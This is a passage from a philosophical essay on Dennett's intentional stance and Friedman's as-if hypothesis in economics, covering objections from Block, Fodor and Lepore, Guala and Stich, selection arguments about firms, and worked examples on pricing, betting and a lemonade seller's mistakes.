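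The answer depends on what controls the body. If it is a computer with a stored list, this is Block's machine operated remotely, and the distance makes no difference. If it is someone who thinks about what the body should do, Dennett has a good reply. His definition applies to systems, and it does not require a system to be contained in one body. If we cut the link between body and operator, the body collapses, which we could not have predicted from the beliefs we ascribed to it. We can therefore use the intentional stance to predict reliably what the body and its operator do together, but not what the body does alone. On this reply, the beliefs are real and belong to the larger system.

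The reply is harder to defend if the operator is pretending. Suppose he makes the body live as a dentist in Leeds who has never thought about Mars. The best interpretation of the body ascribes to it the belief "I am in Leeds", which the operator knows is false of himself. Dennett can look at more of the operator's behaviour, such as what he says to his colleagues on Mars, and conclude that he is pretending. This works only because it includes behaviour that no one in Leeds could observe. If the operator had no colleagues and did nothing but run the body, his behaviour would no longer distinguish a pretender from a believer, but mentalists would say that there was still a difference.

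They would have a simple account of the whole case, in which the operator has the mental states and the body is his instrument. Friedman could treat the body as if it were a dentist as long as the link held. Ross could assign preferences to the body, the operator or both together, and would choose whichever agent gave the best model.

### Fodor and Lepore on rational norms

Block argues that predictable behaviour is not sufficient for intelligence. The philosophers Fodor and Lepore raise a separate objection in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, where they deny that ascribing beliefs to a creature requires assuming it is rational. They take Dennett to hold that any ascription must represent a creature's beliefs as mostly true and mostly coherent, and its desires as mostly for things that would be good for it. They examine two arguments for these rules.

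One argument that beliefs must be mostly true is that natural selection would hardly preserve a capacity for forming mostly false ones. Fodor and Lepore doubt this claim about selection, but say that even if it were true, it would be a biological fact that could have been otherwise. It would not show that states must be mostly true to count as beliefs. Dennett might answer that a system of mostly false states wouldn't deserve the name "belief". Fodor and Lepore reply that we may then have "shmeliefs" instead, which do everything beliefs do but aren't required by definition to be mostly true, and they see no reason why anyone should mind.

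The other argument is that without the rules we could predict nothing. If a creature might fail to draw the obvious conclusion from its beliefs, it might do something utterly stupid. Fodor and Lepore answer that our predictions would still be useful if people drew the conclusion 87 per cent of the time. We can even predict mistakes. We know that the Moon will look larger to our friends when it is near the horizon, without knowing whether any reasoning, good or bad, causes the illusion. If a chess player always falls for a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once), his opponent can count on it. We expect tomorrow's newspaper because the newsboy intends to bring it and people usually do what they intend. We don't first have to work out why delivering it is rational for him.

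Fodor and Lepore are right that prediction doesn't always need the assumption of rationality. But their examples are all familiar situations, where a record of past behaviour is enough. If a flood closes the newsboy's usual street, we can't predict what he will do from the record of his deliveries. We have to ask what someone who wants to deliver papers, and knows the other streets, would sensibly do. This is a good reason to keep Dennett's rules as a method, at least for new situations. It doesn't show that a creature must satisfy the rules to have beliefs, which is the claim Fodor and Lepore set out to refute.

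They also argue more broadly against the view that beliefs are partly a matter of interpretation. They quote a 1987 passage in which Dennett describes an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, "there are no such things as beliefs". They reply that if the assumption of rationality is close enough to the truth to give good predictions, we have no reason to deny that the beliefs exist. This is a strong reply to that view, but it has less force against *True Believers*, where Dennett already says that belief is an objective phenomenon.

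### Guala's middle view

The philosopher of economics Francesco Guala argues in *Preferences* that preferences are neither behaviour nor mental states. He rejects the behavioural view because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences.

Guala takes a preference to be a disposition, like the fragility of a vase. If a vase is fragile, something about it will make it break when we drop it, but the word doesn't tell us what. He writes this as

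C [+ causal basis] → B

where C is the circumstances and B the behaviour. The brackets mean that the ascription leaves out whatever connects the two. In the case of a preference, C includes the agent's beliefs.

The causal basis can vary even within one person. In Guala's example, a man called Tony was once sick after eating pepperoni pizza, and has since refused it three times. The first time he had a gut feeling, the second time he remembered the illness and decided against it, and by the third time he was acting out of habit. It also varies between agents, as two sets of rankings show:

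| Criterion | Cars, best first | Committee member | Job candidates, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X, Y, Z | First | Smith, Jones, Brown |
| Speed | Z, X, Y | Second | Brown, Smith, Jones |
| Price | Y, Z, X | Third | Jones, Brown, Smith |

A car buyer who compares cars two at a time and chooses the one that wins on more criteria may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A university committee that votes on two candidates at a time may likewise prefer Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown and Brown to Smith. The buyer's preferences are circular because he is saving mental effort, and the committee's because it is following the university's rules. We might help the buyer by presenting the cars differently, but the committee needs a new voting procedure.

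Guala thinks that animals have preferences too. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. Dietrich and List could count all of these preferences as mental, since the preferences play the right role in producing behaviour. Guala objects that such a broad use of "mental" would be of little scientific interest unless one science could explain the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots, which he considers unlikely. As a slogan, he assigns committees to sociology, robots to engineering and humans to psychology.

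On his view, a preference can also explain choices, which a mere pattern in them could hardly do. A disposition has a cause, so if Tony refuses the pizza because of a preference, something about him produced the refusal. This explains only a little, and Guala recalls Molière's joke about the doctor who says that opium makes people sleep because of its sleep-inducing power. Knowing Tony's preference lets us predict what he will probably do when the menu changes, but it doesn't explain why he dislikes pepperoni.

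### When the mechanism is known

If we had a complete mechanical account of a system, Friedman would compare it with the as-if hypothesis as he would any two theories, by their simplicity and fruitfulness. He calls a theory simpler if it needs less initial knowledge to make a prediction, and more fruitful if it makes more precise predictions, covers a wider area and suggests more research. A full account of how a tree grows would probably be more precise and have a wider scope, but we might have to measure every twig to use it. Whether to use it would depend on how much the extra accuracy mattered. If the account ever became easy to use, he could drop the hypothesis that leaves seek sunlight without losing anything.

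Dennett thinks the pattern would still be there. He imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like this has happened, but we can predict that the president will confer with the cabinet and relieve the secretary of his duties, that reporters will write about it, and that readers of the editorials will write letters to the editor. Dennett says no imaginable practical extension of physics or biology could predict this sequence.

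Nozick's Martian physicists could predict human behavior from physics alone, but Dennett argues that they would still need the concept of a believer. If they observe, predict and communicate, they have to see themselves as believing and wanting things. A Martian who enters a predicting contest with a human being has also credited the human with a prediction and a wish to win. The concept need not be useful for every system, though. An engineer who understands a thermostat can do without ascribing beliefs to it, and Dennett himself calls such ascriptions a "largely innocuous crutch". The complete account of a thermostat is so short that the intentional stance saves no work, and Bennett would say that the stance unites no cases that the mechanism doesn't already unite.

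A mechanical account is a greater threat to a mentalist, because it could show that the states she ascribed never existed. If a dinner guest turned out to have been looking up his replies in a stored list, she would have to withdraw her claim that he wanted approval. For Guala, a mechanical account explains the preference without replacing it. His example is prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky hold that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. Psychology explains why the utility function has this shape, but economists still use the function to predict choices.

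### Substance and wording

Friedman's account of theories helps separate the verbal disagreements from the rest. He says that a theory is partly a set of hypotheses that facts could contradict, and partly a language, which works like a filing system and should be judged by its usefulness. Whether to call leaves, thermostats and starfish "believers" or "agents" is mostly a question about language, since the label doesn't change anyone's predictions about where the leaves will grow. The same is true of the choice between "beliefs" and "shmeliefs", and of much of the argument between Guala and the mentalists about the word "mental".

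Block's machine is harder to classify, because people who agree about what it does and what is inside it can still disagree about whether it is intelligent. Block denies that this dispute is only about the word "intelligent", as it may seem, because our ordinary concept already allows a performance to mislead us, as Jones's chess does. He is right, and the word also affects what we expect. Someone who thinks that Jones is a genius will wrongly expect him to play well without the two grandmasters.

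The disagreement about what is inside a person is substantive. Mentalists say that something in the driver plays the role of her preference for road B, and psychologists could discover that nothing does. Dennett expects only a loose match between her beliefs and her brain states, and his definition would still hold if there were no match. Friedman's hypothesis about firms makes no prediction about what is inside a person.

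This difference matters most when circumstances change. If a baker really wants the highest profit, we have a reason to expect her to look for a better price when flour becomes more expensive. If we know only that she has so far set the prices she would set if she wanted it, we need some other reason to expect her to keep doing so.

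## Why the predictions should hold, and how far they extend

If a baker has only happened to charge the most profitable prices so far, we need a reason to expect her to continue. Friedman and Dennett both give a selection argument. Friedman argues that firms that priced badly have mostly gone out of business, and Dennett argues that creatures that reasoned badly have mostly died without descendants. Both infer that the survivors behave nearly rationally, because systems that didn't would have disappeared.

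### Firms and experts

Friedman argues that if a firm's behaviour happens to match what a well-informed maximizer would do, the firm prospers and gains resources to expand, whatever motivates its managers. Otherwise, it loses resources and can survive only if someone supplies more from outside. He concludes that we can accept the hypothesis largely because it sums up the conditions for survival.

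Friedman's argument about the billiard player resembles his argument about firms but works differently. We call a player an expert only if his shots usually go in, so when we choose to predict an expert's shots, we have already selected a successful player. That is a good reason to expect him to keep succeeding on an ordinary table, but we learn little from it about how he would do on an oval one. With firms, competition has to do the selecting by removing the unsuccessful ones, and whether it does is a question of fact.

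### Alchian's travellers

The economist Armen Alchian had published a similar argument three years earlier in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), as Friedman acknowledges in a footnote, but Alchian's conclusion was more modest. On his account, firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses. A survivor needs only to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing.

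Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on roads they have chosen at random. Only one road has any petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that only travellers on that road will still be moving after a while, although none of them chose it for the petrol. If the petrol moves to another road, the people stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of travel changes without anyone having changed direction. Alchian thinks that economists can similarly predict how the set of surviving firms will differ after circumstances change, but not that any particular firm will change.

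He also warns against taking long survival as a sign of skill. In an example he borrows from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. If they toss once a second for eight hours a day, Alchian says, about a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years. If they leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so will still be playing after a thousand. So a firm's survival for a century is little evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started out with it.

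According to *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008), evolutionary economists praise Alchian's article, while standard economists value it as a powerful defence of maximization. The evolutionary economists seem to have the better claim to it, because a firm can make a profit every year without coming close to maximizing it.

### A wrong price that costs little

Suppose that a firm can make a product for 10 a unit and that its demand has a constant elasticity e, which means that a 1% higher price loses it about e% of its sales. It sells k × p^(−e) units at a price p, where k is a constant, so its profit is

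(p − 10) × k × p^(−e)

Profit is greatest when p = 10e/(e − 1). If e is 3, a profit-maximizing firm charges 15. A firm that always adds 50% to its cost also charges 15. If the cost rises to 12, both firms charge 18. As long as e stays at 3, we can't distinguish the two firms by how their prices respond to costs.

Now suppose that e falls to 2, perhaps because a rival product has disappeared. If k is 3,600, the results are as follows:

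| | Price | Units sold | Profit on each unit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 20 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| Firm that adds 50% | 15 | 16 | 5 | 80 |

An economist who predicts the second firm's price by assuming that it maximizes will be a third too high, and will expect it to sell little more than half of what it does sell. Yet the firm earns only about 11% less than it could. A price that is too low brings in extra customers, who make up for most of what the firm loses on each sale. (The baker who always added $2 to her costs also lost about 11% of her possible profit when flour became more expensive.)

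On Alchian's account, this firm is safe, because 80 is a profit. On Friedman's, it should lose ground to the maximizers, but very slowly. Suppose each firm starts with capital of 1,000 and reinvests all its profits, and that as they grow the maximizer keeps earning 9% a year and the rule-follower 8%. The rule-follower would take 75 years to fall to half the maximizer's size, and demand would very probably change again in that time.

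Here selection gives us reason to think that surviving firms earn nearly as much as they could, but not that they charge nearly the prices a maximizer would. This matters because economists often want to predict prices. The argument works better when many firms sell an identical product, because competition then pushes the price close to cost, and a firm that wastes even a little makes a loss.

### A record of successful predictions

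Friedman relied even more on the long record of uncontradicted predictions, and he added that nobody had developed a coherent alternative that economists widely accepted.

In the mark-up example, suppose economists correctly predicted the second firm's price through a thousand changes in its costs, all while e was 3. None of these cases gave the hypothesis of profit maximization the chance to fail that Friedman asks for, because the mark-up rule implies the same price as maximization in each one. The two would have implied different prices only if the elasticity had changed, so the number of successful predictions matters less than whether they include circumstances in which the two differ.

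Friedman was right, though, to insist that critics offer a definite rival. The economist R. A. Gordon had claimed that businessmen have an "irresistible tendency" to base prices on average cost, but he also allowed them to lower prices to meet competition and raise them when buyers are plentiful. Friedman asked what evidence could contradict this. A fixed mark-up of 50% can be contradicted, since at a cost of 10 it allows only a price of 15.

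### Does competition remove the others?

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley examine the selection argument mathematically. They separate two claims that its defenders usually make together. The first is that competition removes firms that do not maximize profits. The second is that the market will then, in the long run, look like the standard model, in which every firm maximizes profits.

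Competition could remove less profitable firms if the firms that earn the most have the most to reinvest. Blume and Easley associate this idea mainly with the economist Sidney Winter, who wrote *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), and with his later work with Richard Nelson. Winter and Nelson claimed that maximizers' retained earnings would grow fastest, so maximizers would come to dominate.

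In the model that Blume and Easley use to test this, each firm has one owner, who cannot borrow or lend. Each period she spends some of the firm's revenue on herself and the rest on materials, which become goods to sell in the next period. Her firm follows a fixed rule, which may not be the most profitable one. Her survival depends on β × R, where R is what she gets back from one more dollar invested and β is her discount factor, the weight she gives to enjoyment in the next period compared with the same enjoyment now. If one owner's β × R stays below another's by a steady margin, her share of all capital shrinks towards zero.

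So if two owners are equally patient, a maximizer with consistently higher returns drives out the other firm. But the result can reverse if the maximizer's owner is less patient. Suppose the maximizer turns a dollar into $1.09 and its owner's β is 0.95, while the firm with the mark-up rule turns a dollar into $1.08 and its owner's β is 0.97. Multiplying each return by β gives about 1.036 for the maximizer and 1.048 for the other firm. The maximizer shrinks relative to its rival because its owner spends too much of what it earns.

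The second claim holds up less well. When the surviving firms' earnings change, so does their output, which changes prices and then earnings again. Blume and Easley give examples in which prices react so strongly to output that the economy never settles, but cycles endlessly or moves chaotically. An economist who assumes that the market has reached the standard equilibrium could therefore be wrong about prices even if she is right that every surviving firm maximizes.

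Real firms can also raise money from investors. If all investors foresee profits correctly, they never fund a badly run firm, so competition has no bad firms to remove. If investors disagree, some will fund bad firms, and Blume and Easley construct examples in which the mistaken investors keep growing richer. Friedman had mentioned in passing that outside resources could keep a losing firm alive, and this is a serious exception.

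Blume and Easley quote the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who said that if we believe in profit maximization because of selection, we should assume selection and not the maximization that it produces "in certain circumstances". Friedman could hardly object in principle, since he preferred to explain the position of leaves by how they grow, not by an imaginary search for sunlight. A theory of selection would help to show when the hypothesis of profit maximization will fail, as a theory of growth does for the hypothesis that leaves seek sunlight.

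### Does competition reward true beliefs?

Friedman's hypothesis also treats firms as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products, and under Dennett's rules we ascribe mostly true beliefs to people. Perhaps competition favours true beliefs as well as good decisions.

Repeated betting can shift wealth toward people with more accurate beliefs. Suppose that the chance of rain each day is 0.6. Anna and Ben start with equal wealth and bet all of it every day at the same odds, dividing it between "rain" and "dry" in proportion to the chance they give each. Anna correctly puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and divides her money 60 to 40. Ben puts it at 0.8 and divides his 80 to 20. On a wet day, Ben's wealth is multiplied by 80/60, or 4/3, relative to Anna's, and on a dry day by 20/40, or 1/2. After 30 days, 18 of them wet, Ben's wealth is (4/3)¹⁸ × (1/2)¹², or about 4%, of Anna's.

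Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, study this kind of selection in whole economies. In complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible outcome, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives. Other things being equal, the survivors are people who revise their probabilities correctly as evidence comes in and who did not rule out the truth at the start. Among these, selection favours people with fewer unknown quantities to learn about. In incomplete markets these results can fail, and people's tastes can also affect who survives.

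*Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of the theorems about when a trader's share of wealth shrinks to nothing. Blume and Easley later show that the conditions they and others had found necessary for survival are not sufficient. Even without these corrections, the results for complete markets would not help much with a baker, since nobody sells a claim that pays out if her customers stop buying rye bread, and she can be wrong about them for years while her shop stays open.

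### Dennett's appeal to evolution and design

According to Dennett, the intentional stance works on a thermostat because engineers designed it to be easy to understand and control from that stance. It works on people because evolution has designed us to be rational, so that we believe and want what we ought to. He says our long evolutionary history guarantees that using the stance on us is "a safe bet". He calls this answer true but uninformative, because it doesn't explain how the brain manages to be rational, which nobody knows. In 1971 he had applied the same reasoning to creatures on another planet, saying we could treat them as rational if we had reason to think natural selection had produced them.

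The philosopher Stephen Stich disputes this argument in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011). He says that natural selection favours useful beliefs, and that false beliefs are sometimes more useful than true ones. His example is an animal that falls ill after eating something and then believes that all similar foods are poisonous. Suppose that one in 20 of these foods is poisonous, and that being poisoned is as bad as missing 50 meals. An animal that avoids all 20 misses 19 good meals. An animal that eats them all gains those 19 meals but loses the equivalent of 50. The cautious animal does better, although it is wrong about 19 of the 20 foods.

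Dennett could reply that we should ascribe a different belief to the animal. Perhaps it thinks that each food is slightly risky, which is true, and that the risk isn't worth taking. To decide between these ascriptions, we could observe the animal in a famine, when missing a meal is more dangerous than usual. It should start to eat the foods if it thinks they are slightly risky, but not if it thinks they are all poisonous. Stich is right that evolution permits either result, so the reply saves the assumption of true beliefs only if the animal eats.

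Stich's other objection is that even if selection did favour true beliefs, it need not favour valid reasoning. An invalid method that usually gives the right answer would do just as well in ordinary conditions, and people do go wrong when they use such methods more widely. Dennett could define "rational" as whatever natural selection favours, but Stich points out that this would make the argument a tautology. We could no longer use logic and decision theory to work out what a creature ought to believe. We would have to study its body, surroundings and history, which the intentional stance was supposed to make unnecessary.

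I think Stich wins this argument, but that damages Dennett's explanation of his method more than the method itself. Evolution gives us some reason to expect people to behave sensibly about food, danger and each other in conditions like those our ancestors lived in. It gives us much less reason to expect them to choose a pension sensibly. For that we mostly rely on experience, and Dennett does say that the stance works on people almost all the time. So his best evidence, like Friedman's, is a record of success, and we need to know what kinds of case that record includes.

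### Price lists and letters

Friedman uses basing-point pricing to discuss how far success with one kind of case supports predictions about another. Suppose every steel mill quotes the Pittsburgh price plus the cost of freight from Pittsburgh, wherever the mill is. If the Pittsburgh price is $40 a ton and freight to Chicago costs $7, a buyer in Chicago pays $47 a ton to any mill, even one across the street. Sellers who follow this system never undercut one another.

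Friedman starts from the assumption that businessmen seek the highest returns by any means, including monopoly. It implies that they will tend to adopt basing-point pricing when four conditions hold:

- demand shifts from place to place
- transport is expensive
- open price agreements are illegal
- there are few producers

If we generally find the practice where these conditions hold, the hypothesis predicts market behaviour well.

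But a government lawyer wants to know which firms to prosecute under the Sherman Act, the American law against a "conspiracy in restraint of trade". For this purpose, he assumes that the firms set up the system in order to collude, and infers that they are part of a conspiracy. He tests this by looking for letters, memorandums or other evidence that a court would accept. Friedman says that a hypothesis that works for the economist may not work for the lawyer, and vice versa. Without other evidence, success with one kind of phenomenon should make us more confident about the other, but how much more is hard to say and depends on how closely related we judge the two to be.

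One large mill might publish its price list and the others might copy it, each because it fears a price war, without anyone writing a letter. The mills would then charge what they would have charged if they had conspired. The hypothesis that they act as if they had conspired is enough for an economist who is predicting prices. But it can mislead a lawyer who needs to know whether they did conspire, or anyone else whose purpose depends on what the firms intended or said to one another.

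### Coarse predictions

Friedman applies his hypothesis mostly to groups of firms. He says that the economist Alfred Marshall's method of grouping firms into industries suits problems in which something affects all the firms alike, such as a rise in the cost of materials, but not problems that depend on differences between firms. Even wheat farming, the usual example of perfect competition, may not count as competitive if we want to explain why local grain elevators pay different prices for wheat.

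Predicting a group can be easier than predicting its members. If half the firms charge 1 too much and half charge 1 too little, the average price is still right. But this works only if the mistakes offset each other. If every firm adds 50% to a cost of 10 when the best price is 20, the average price will be 15, and an economist who predicted 20 will be as wrong about the industry as about each firm.

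Dennett uses the intentional stance to predict what individuals will do, but only in broad terms. In chess, it narrows a player's likely moves to a handful, and to a single move only when one is clearly best. Similarly, Dennett says, we may be confident that a politician will side with the unions against his party, but we can't predict the words of his speech.

Dennett considers this lack of detail a strength, because it lets us chain predictions together. If we are 95% sure of each of four steps, given the ones before, we can be about 81% sure of the whole chain. If we demand so much detail that we are only 60% sure of each step, the figure falls to 13%. But a coarse prediction isn't always useful. A broker who wants to buy just before a particular trader needs to know the trader's exact order, which he can't predict from the stance.

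### Circumstances nobody has observed

Friedman holds that we have to test a hypothesis to find out where it is valid, as with the falling ball. His account therefore gives us little reason to trust predictions about wholly new conditions, beyond what related cases support. Selection justifies a few more predictions, but only about the long run. If the elasticity falls to 2 for the first time, we may expect firms that charge about 20 to become more common eventually. But selection alone gives us no reason to expect a firm that now charges 15 to raise its price next week.

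Dennett's method extends more readily to new events than Friedman's. We can predict how a cabinet would react if the secretary of state confessed to spying, though none ever has. Dennett's example of the improved thermostat suggests a reason. A system with many ways of learning about its surroundings can adjust its behaviour when they change. So the more varied the situations in which we have already predicted a system's behaviour, the more reason we have to trust the intentional stance in a new one.

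A simple thermostat gives us almost no such reason. It may have kept a house warm for ten winters, but if someone lights a fire beside it, it will turn off the boiler while the bedrooms are still cold. Someone who ascribes to it a desire for a warm house wouldn't expect this, but someone who knows where the sensor is could have predicted it. The stance can also fail for people, since, as Dennett accepts, nobody is immune to fatigue or malfunction.

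Knowing why a system has behaved well so far can therefore be more useful than a long record of its good behaviour. Suppose one of Alchian's travellers chose the road with the petrol because she had a map, and another chose it by chance. If they both hear that the petrol has moved, she will probably turn off, and he may drive on until his tank is empty. Their journeys are the same before the petrol moves, so an observer has to find out who has the map to predict who will turn off.

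## Irrational behaviour and empty ascriptions

Suppose the traveller with the map hears that the petrol has moved, drives past the turning and runs out of fuel. An observer who predicted that she would turn off can blame her reasoning, but then he must explain why he should keep using a method that assumes she reasons well. He can also decide that she wanted something else, perhaps to see how far one tank would take her. This is easier, and if nothing limits the desires he can ascribe to her, he can do it after every failed prediction.

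### The boy who gives the wrong change

Stich describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little change. Stich doesn't state the price. If a glass costs 12 cents, a customer who pays with a quarter should get 13 cents back, but the boy hands over a dime and a penny.

A boy who knew the price, knew what a quarter is worth, wanted to give the right change and reasoned well would have handed over 13 cents. At least one of these ascriptions must be wrong. Dennett wrote in 1971 that we look for a surprising belief or goal before we question someone's rationality. Stich thinks this gets the boy wrong. He assumes the boy can't yet do sums well in his head, and it doesn't occur to Stich that the boy might think quarters are worth 23 cents or want to cheat him. Similarly, when people fail the deceptively hard reasoning puzzles of the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird,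 we assume they made a mistake, not that they misunderstood the instructions or wanted to get the answer wrong.

Several explanations fit the boy's first sale, but they differ about what he will do next:

| Explanation | Change from two dimes (8 cents is right) | Pennies he gives someone who wants change for a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| He thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents | 8 | 23 |
| He thinks a glass costs 14 cents | 6 | 25 |
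| He wants to cheat | Fewer than 8 | Fewer than 25, if he expects nobody to count |
| He is bad at subtraction | Sometimes too little, sometimes too much | 25 |
| He learned "a dime and a penny from a quarter" when a glass cost 14 cents, and still does it | 8 | 25 |

Bad subtraction and the old habit are both failures of reasoning, but a predictor can still make predictions from either. The habit even allows an exact prediction, that everyone who pays with a quarter will get 11 cents back. So a predictor can stop assuming that the boy is fully rational and still predict his behaviour.

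### Mistakes that we understand

Stich objects that if "belief" meant the kind of state Dennett's ideal reasoner has, we could no longer describe ordinary mistakes. He imagines an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he miscalculated the setting by hand, or perhaps he saw an asteroid through the window but forgot to allow for its gravity. Both explanations are easy to understand, and the difference matters in practice, because in the first case he should check his sums and in the second he needs a reminder about asteroids. Neither explanation makes sense for an ideally rational system.

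Another of his examples is Oscar, a safety engineer who fails to stop an operation that causes an explosion. Oscar's data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognized as a sign of danger. But nobody could have known this at the time, because a mathematician proved the necessary theorem only six months later. We say that Oscar believed the data and did not believe the equation, and we excuse him for that reason. Dennett's allowance for conclusions that don't bear on what a system is about to do doesn't apply here, because the equation bore directly on Oscar's decision.

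Stich contrasts Oscar with Otto, whose job is to memorize instructions such as "if the red light flashes, order everyone out". The light flashes and Otto does nothing. If he says he knew the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to give the order, we don't believe him. We suspect he was asleep or had a sinister motive. So Dennett's description of what we do is right for Otto but wrong for Oscar and the boy. Stich's explanation is that we compare people with ourselves, not with an ideal. We accept mistakes we can imagine making, and look for hidden beliefs and motives behind mistakes we can't.

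This explanation fits how we treat other people, but it would work badly for predicting systems unlike the predictor. A weak chess player who asks what she would do in a chess computer's place will usually predict the wrong move. She would do better to ask a strong player which move is best.

Stich also worries that if contradictory beliefs are impossible by definition, then psychologists who study bad reasoning are studying something that can't happen. Stich (1985) later sides with the psychologists and argues that the philosophical arguments against demonstrating irrationality by experiment are mistaken.

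### No fact about what the boy believed

*Making Sense of Ourselves*, Dennett's (1981) reply to Stich, discusses the lemonade seller. Dennett answers, as *True Believers* does about people who deceive themselves, that there may be no fact about exactly what the seller believes. He compares the case to a partly melted audio amplifier. We can't draw its wiring diagram, because the diagram shows how the parts connect in an intact amplifier. To describe the damage, we have to talk about the metal. Similarly, to explain a mistake in reasoning, we have to leave the intentional stance for the design stance, or even the physical stance.

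This answer is plausible for one question about the boy, whether he believed that 25 − 12 = 11. It is hard to know what would make "yes" or "no" correct. He would probably have said 13 if asked, yet he handed over 11. Nothing else he does depends on the answer, so we lose nothing by saying that there isn't one.

It is much less plausible for other questions. The boy believed that he had given the right change. We can tell because, if the customer points out the mistake, the boy will probably look surprised and hand over two more pennies. A cheat might hand them over too, but he wouldn't be surprised. It is also clear that Oscar did not believe the equation. The comparison with the broken amplifier therefore makes mistakes look stranger than they are, since a normal boy sometimes subtracts wrongly.

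Dennett seems to have gone too far when he wrote that the intentional stance puts the prediction of lapses "in principle beyond its scope". He conceded in a footnote that we do predict lapses, as when we say that a chess player will forget about our knight once we move the queen. He thought that rigorous support would turn such a hunch into a prediction from the design or physical stance. But "he will forget about the knight" still describes what the player knows, wants and overlooks. A psychologist could get good evidence for the prediction by testing it on a thousand players, without finding out how any of their brains work.

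### Does the reply save the view or shield it?

The answer depends on whether we still count the mistakes. Suppose the boy makes 100 sales and gives the right change in 90. If we treat the other ten as breakdowns and leave them out, the assumption that he is rational succeeds in 90 cases out of 90. A boy who makes 40 mistakes in 100 sales would also get a perfect score, 60 out of 60. If we leave out every failure, nothing anyone does can lower the score, and the reply only protects the view from counterexamples. We should count the mistakes, which makes the scores 90 and 60 out of 100.

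*True Believers* supports the honest count, since Dennett says there that the objective fact is that the strategy works as well as it does, "which is not perfectly". On this reading, mistakes are like the noise in his bar code pictures. They make the pattern less useful, and enough of them destroy it. The reply saves the view, but only because Dennett accepts that rationality is a matter of degree, which he did more readily in *True Believers* than in 1971.

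Stich suggested that Dennett wanted to secure our status as believers and moral agents against whatever scientists might find inside our heads. Dennett agreed that this was his aim. He wanted the claim that people have beliefs to survive "almost any imaginable discoveries in cognitive and physiological psychology". His definition protects the claim from discoveries about the brain, but not from discoveries about behaviour. If people's behaviour became as unpredictable from their supposed beliefs as it is from their horoscopes, Dennett would have to say that they were not believers.

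### Building the mistakes in

Stich calls another possible answer the "soft line". The predictor assumes a reasoner with specified defects, such as a poor memory or a tendency to subtract wrongly, and tests which defects best predict the person's behaviour. Dennett had considered a similar idea in 1971, imagining a set of inferences for each system that would contain every valid inference if the system were ideal and fewer if it were not. But he saw no principled way to decide how many to leave out. He thought allowing a fixed amount of error would be like adding a rule to chess that a game still counts as legal if it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves.

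The comparison is weak because the rules of chess define what a legal game is, whereas a theory of how people reason has to fit the people. If ten-year-olds tend to overlook a certain inference, a theory that omits that inference will predict their behaviour better. Dennett later accepted that we learn many generalizations about how people actually think, though he insisted that these are added to a framework that assumes rationality. Stich prefers this position to Dennett's earlier one but would drop the ideal of rationality altogether.

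Dennett had reason to be cautious, however, because a predictor who may choose any defects he likes can match any behaviour. For each of the boy's sales, the predictor can invent a slip in subtraction that gives the amount the boy handed over. The intentional stance would then never fail with anyone, because the predictor could always find some combination of beliefs, goals and mistakes that fits.

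### What would defeat each view

Friedman deals with errors by comparing hypotheses. He would also reject a hypothesis that experience contradicts "frequently", but he never says how often is too often, so his judgment depends mostly on the comparison. He holds that criticism of a theory's unrealistic assumptions is largely irrelevant unless the critic can show that another hypothesis predicts better over as wide a range.

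Suppose that 70 of the boy's 100 customers pay with a quarter, and that he always gives them a dime and a penny out of habit. The hypothesis that he calculates the right change predicts only the other 30 sales correctly, while the hypothesis about his habit predicts all 100. Friedman would use the habit to predict the change. But we can't predict from the habit whether the boy will buy more lemons when he runs low, or move his stand to the shady side of the street. If treating him as a sensible seller predicts these things well, Friedman would keep that hypothesis but exclude giving change for a quarter from its range of validity.

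Excluding failures from a hypothesis's range can shield it as effectively as calling them breakdowns. An economist who excludes every failure is left with a hypothesis that is true only of its past successes. An exclusion avoids this only if it helps us predict the next case. If we know that he gives the wrong change from a quarter, we can predict what will happen when the next customer hands him one, which we can't do if we know only that something went wrong at a quarter past three. The same is true when a follower of Dennett explains a failure as a malfunction.

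Friedman would count a hypothesis as defeated when a rival did better across its whole range. He did not expect this to happen quickly in economics, because economists can rarely run controlled experiments and have to rely on indirect evidence. He complained that unsuccessful hypotheses "are seldom downed for good and are always cropping up again".

For Dennett, ascribing a particular set of beliefs to the boy fails if another set predicts him better, and a system that no set predicts well isn't an intentional system. But neither failure would refute his definition of a believer as an intentional system, because the definition would still correctly identify the believers. A counterexample would have to be a case in which prediction succeeds without belief, as Block tried to provide, or one in which there is belief but the assumption of rationality fails. Oscar's case is of the second kind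 and counts against the strict version, which assumes an ideal reasoner.

### A utility function for any history

A predictor can also go wrong when his ascription never fails. For any system, we can write down a utility function that it maximizes. Let h* be its complete history, which means everything that it ever does and everything that happens to it. Then define

u(h*) = 1, and u(h) = 0 for every other history h.

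The system could only get a utility of 1 by doing what it actually did, so it did the best thing possible by this standard. This also holds under uncertainty. Suppose the system chose act a\* and the state of the world turned out to be s\*. The expected utility of a\* was p(s\*), since a\* produces h\* only when paired with s\*. Every other act had an expected utility of 0, because any history that contains a different act isn't h\*. So the system maximized expected utility as long as it gave s\* some chance of being true.

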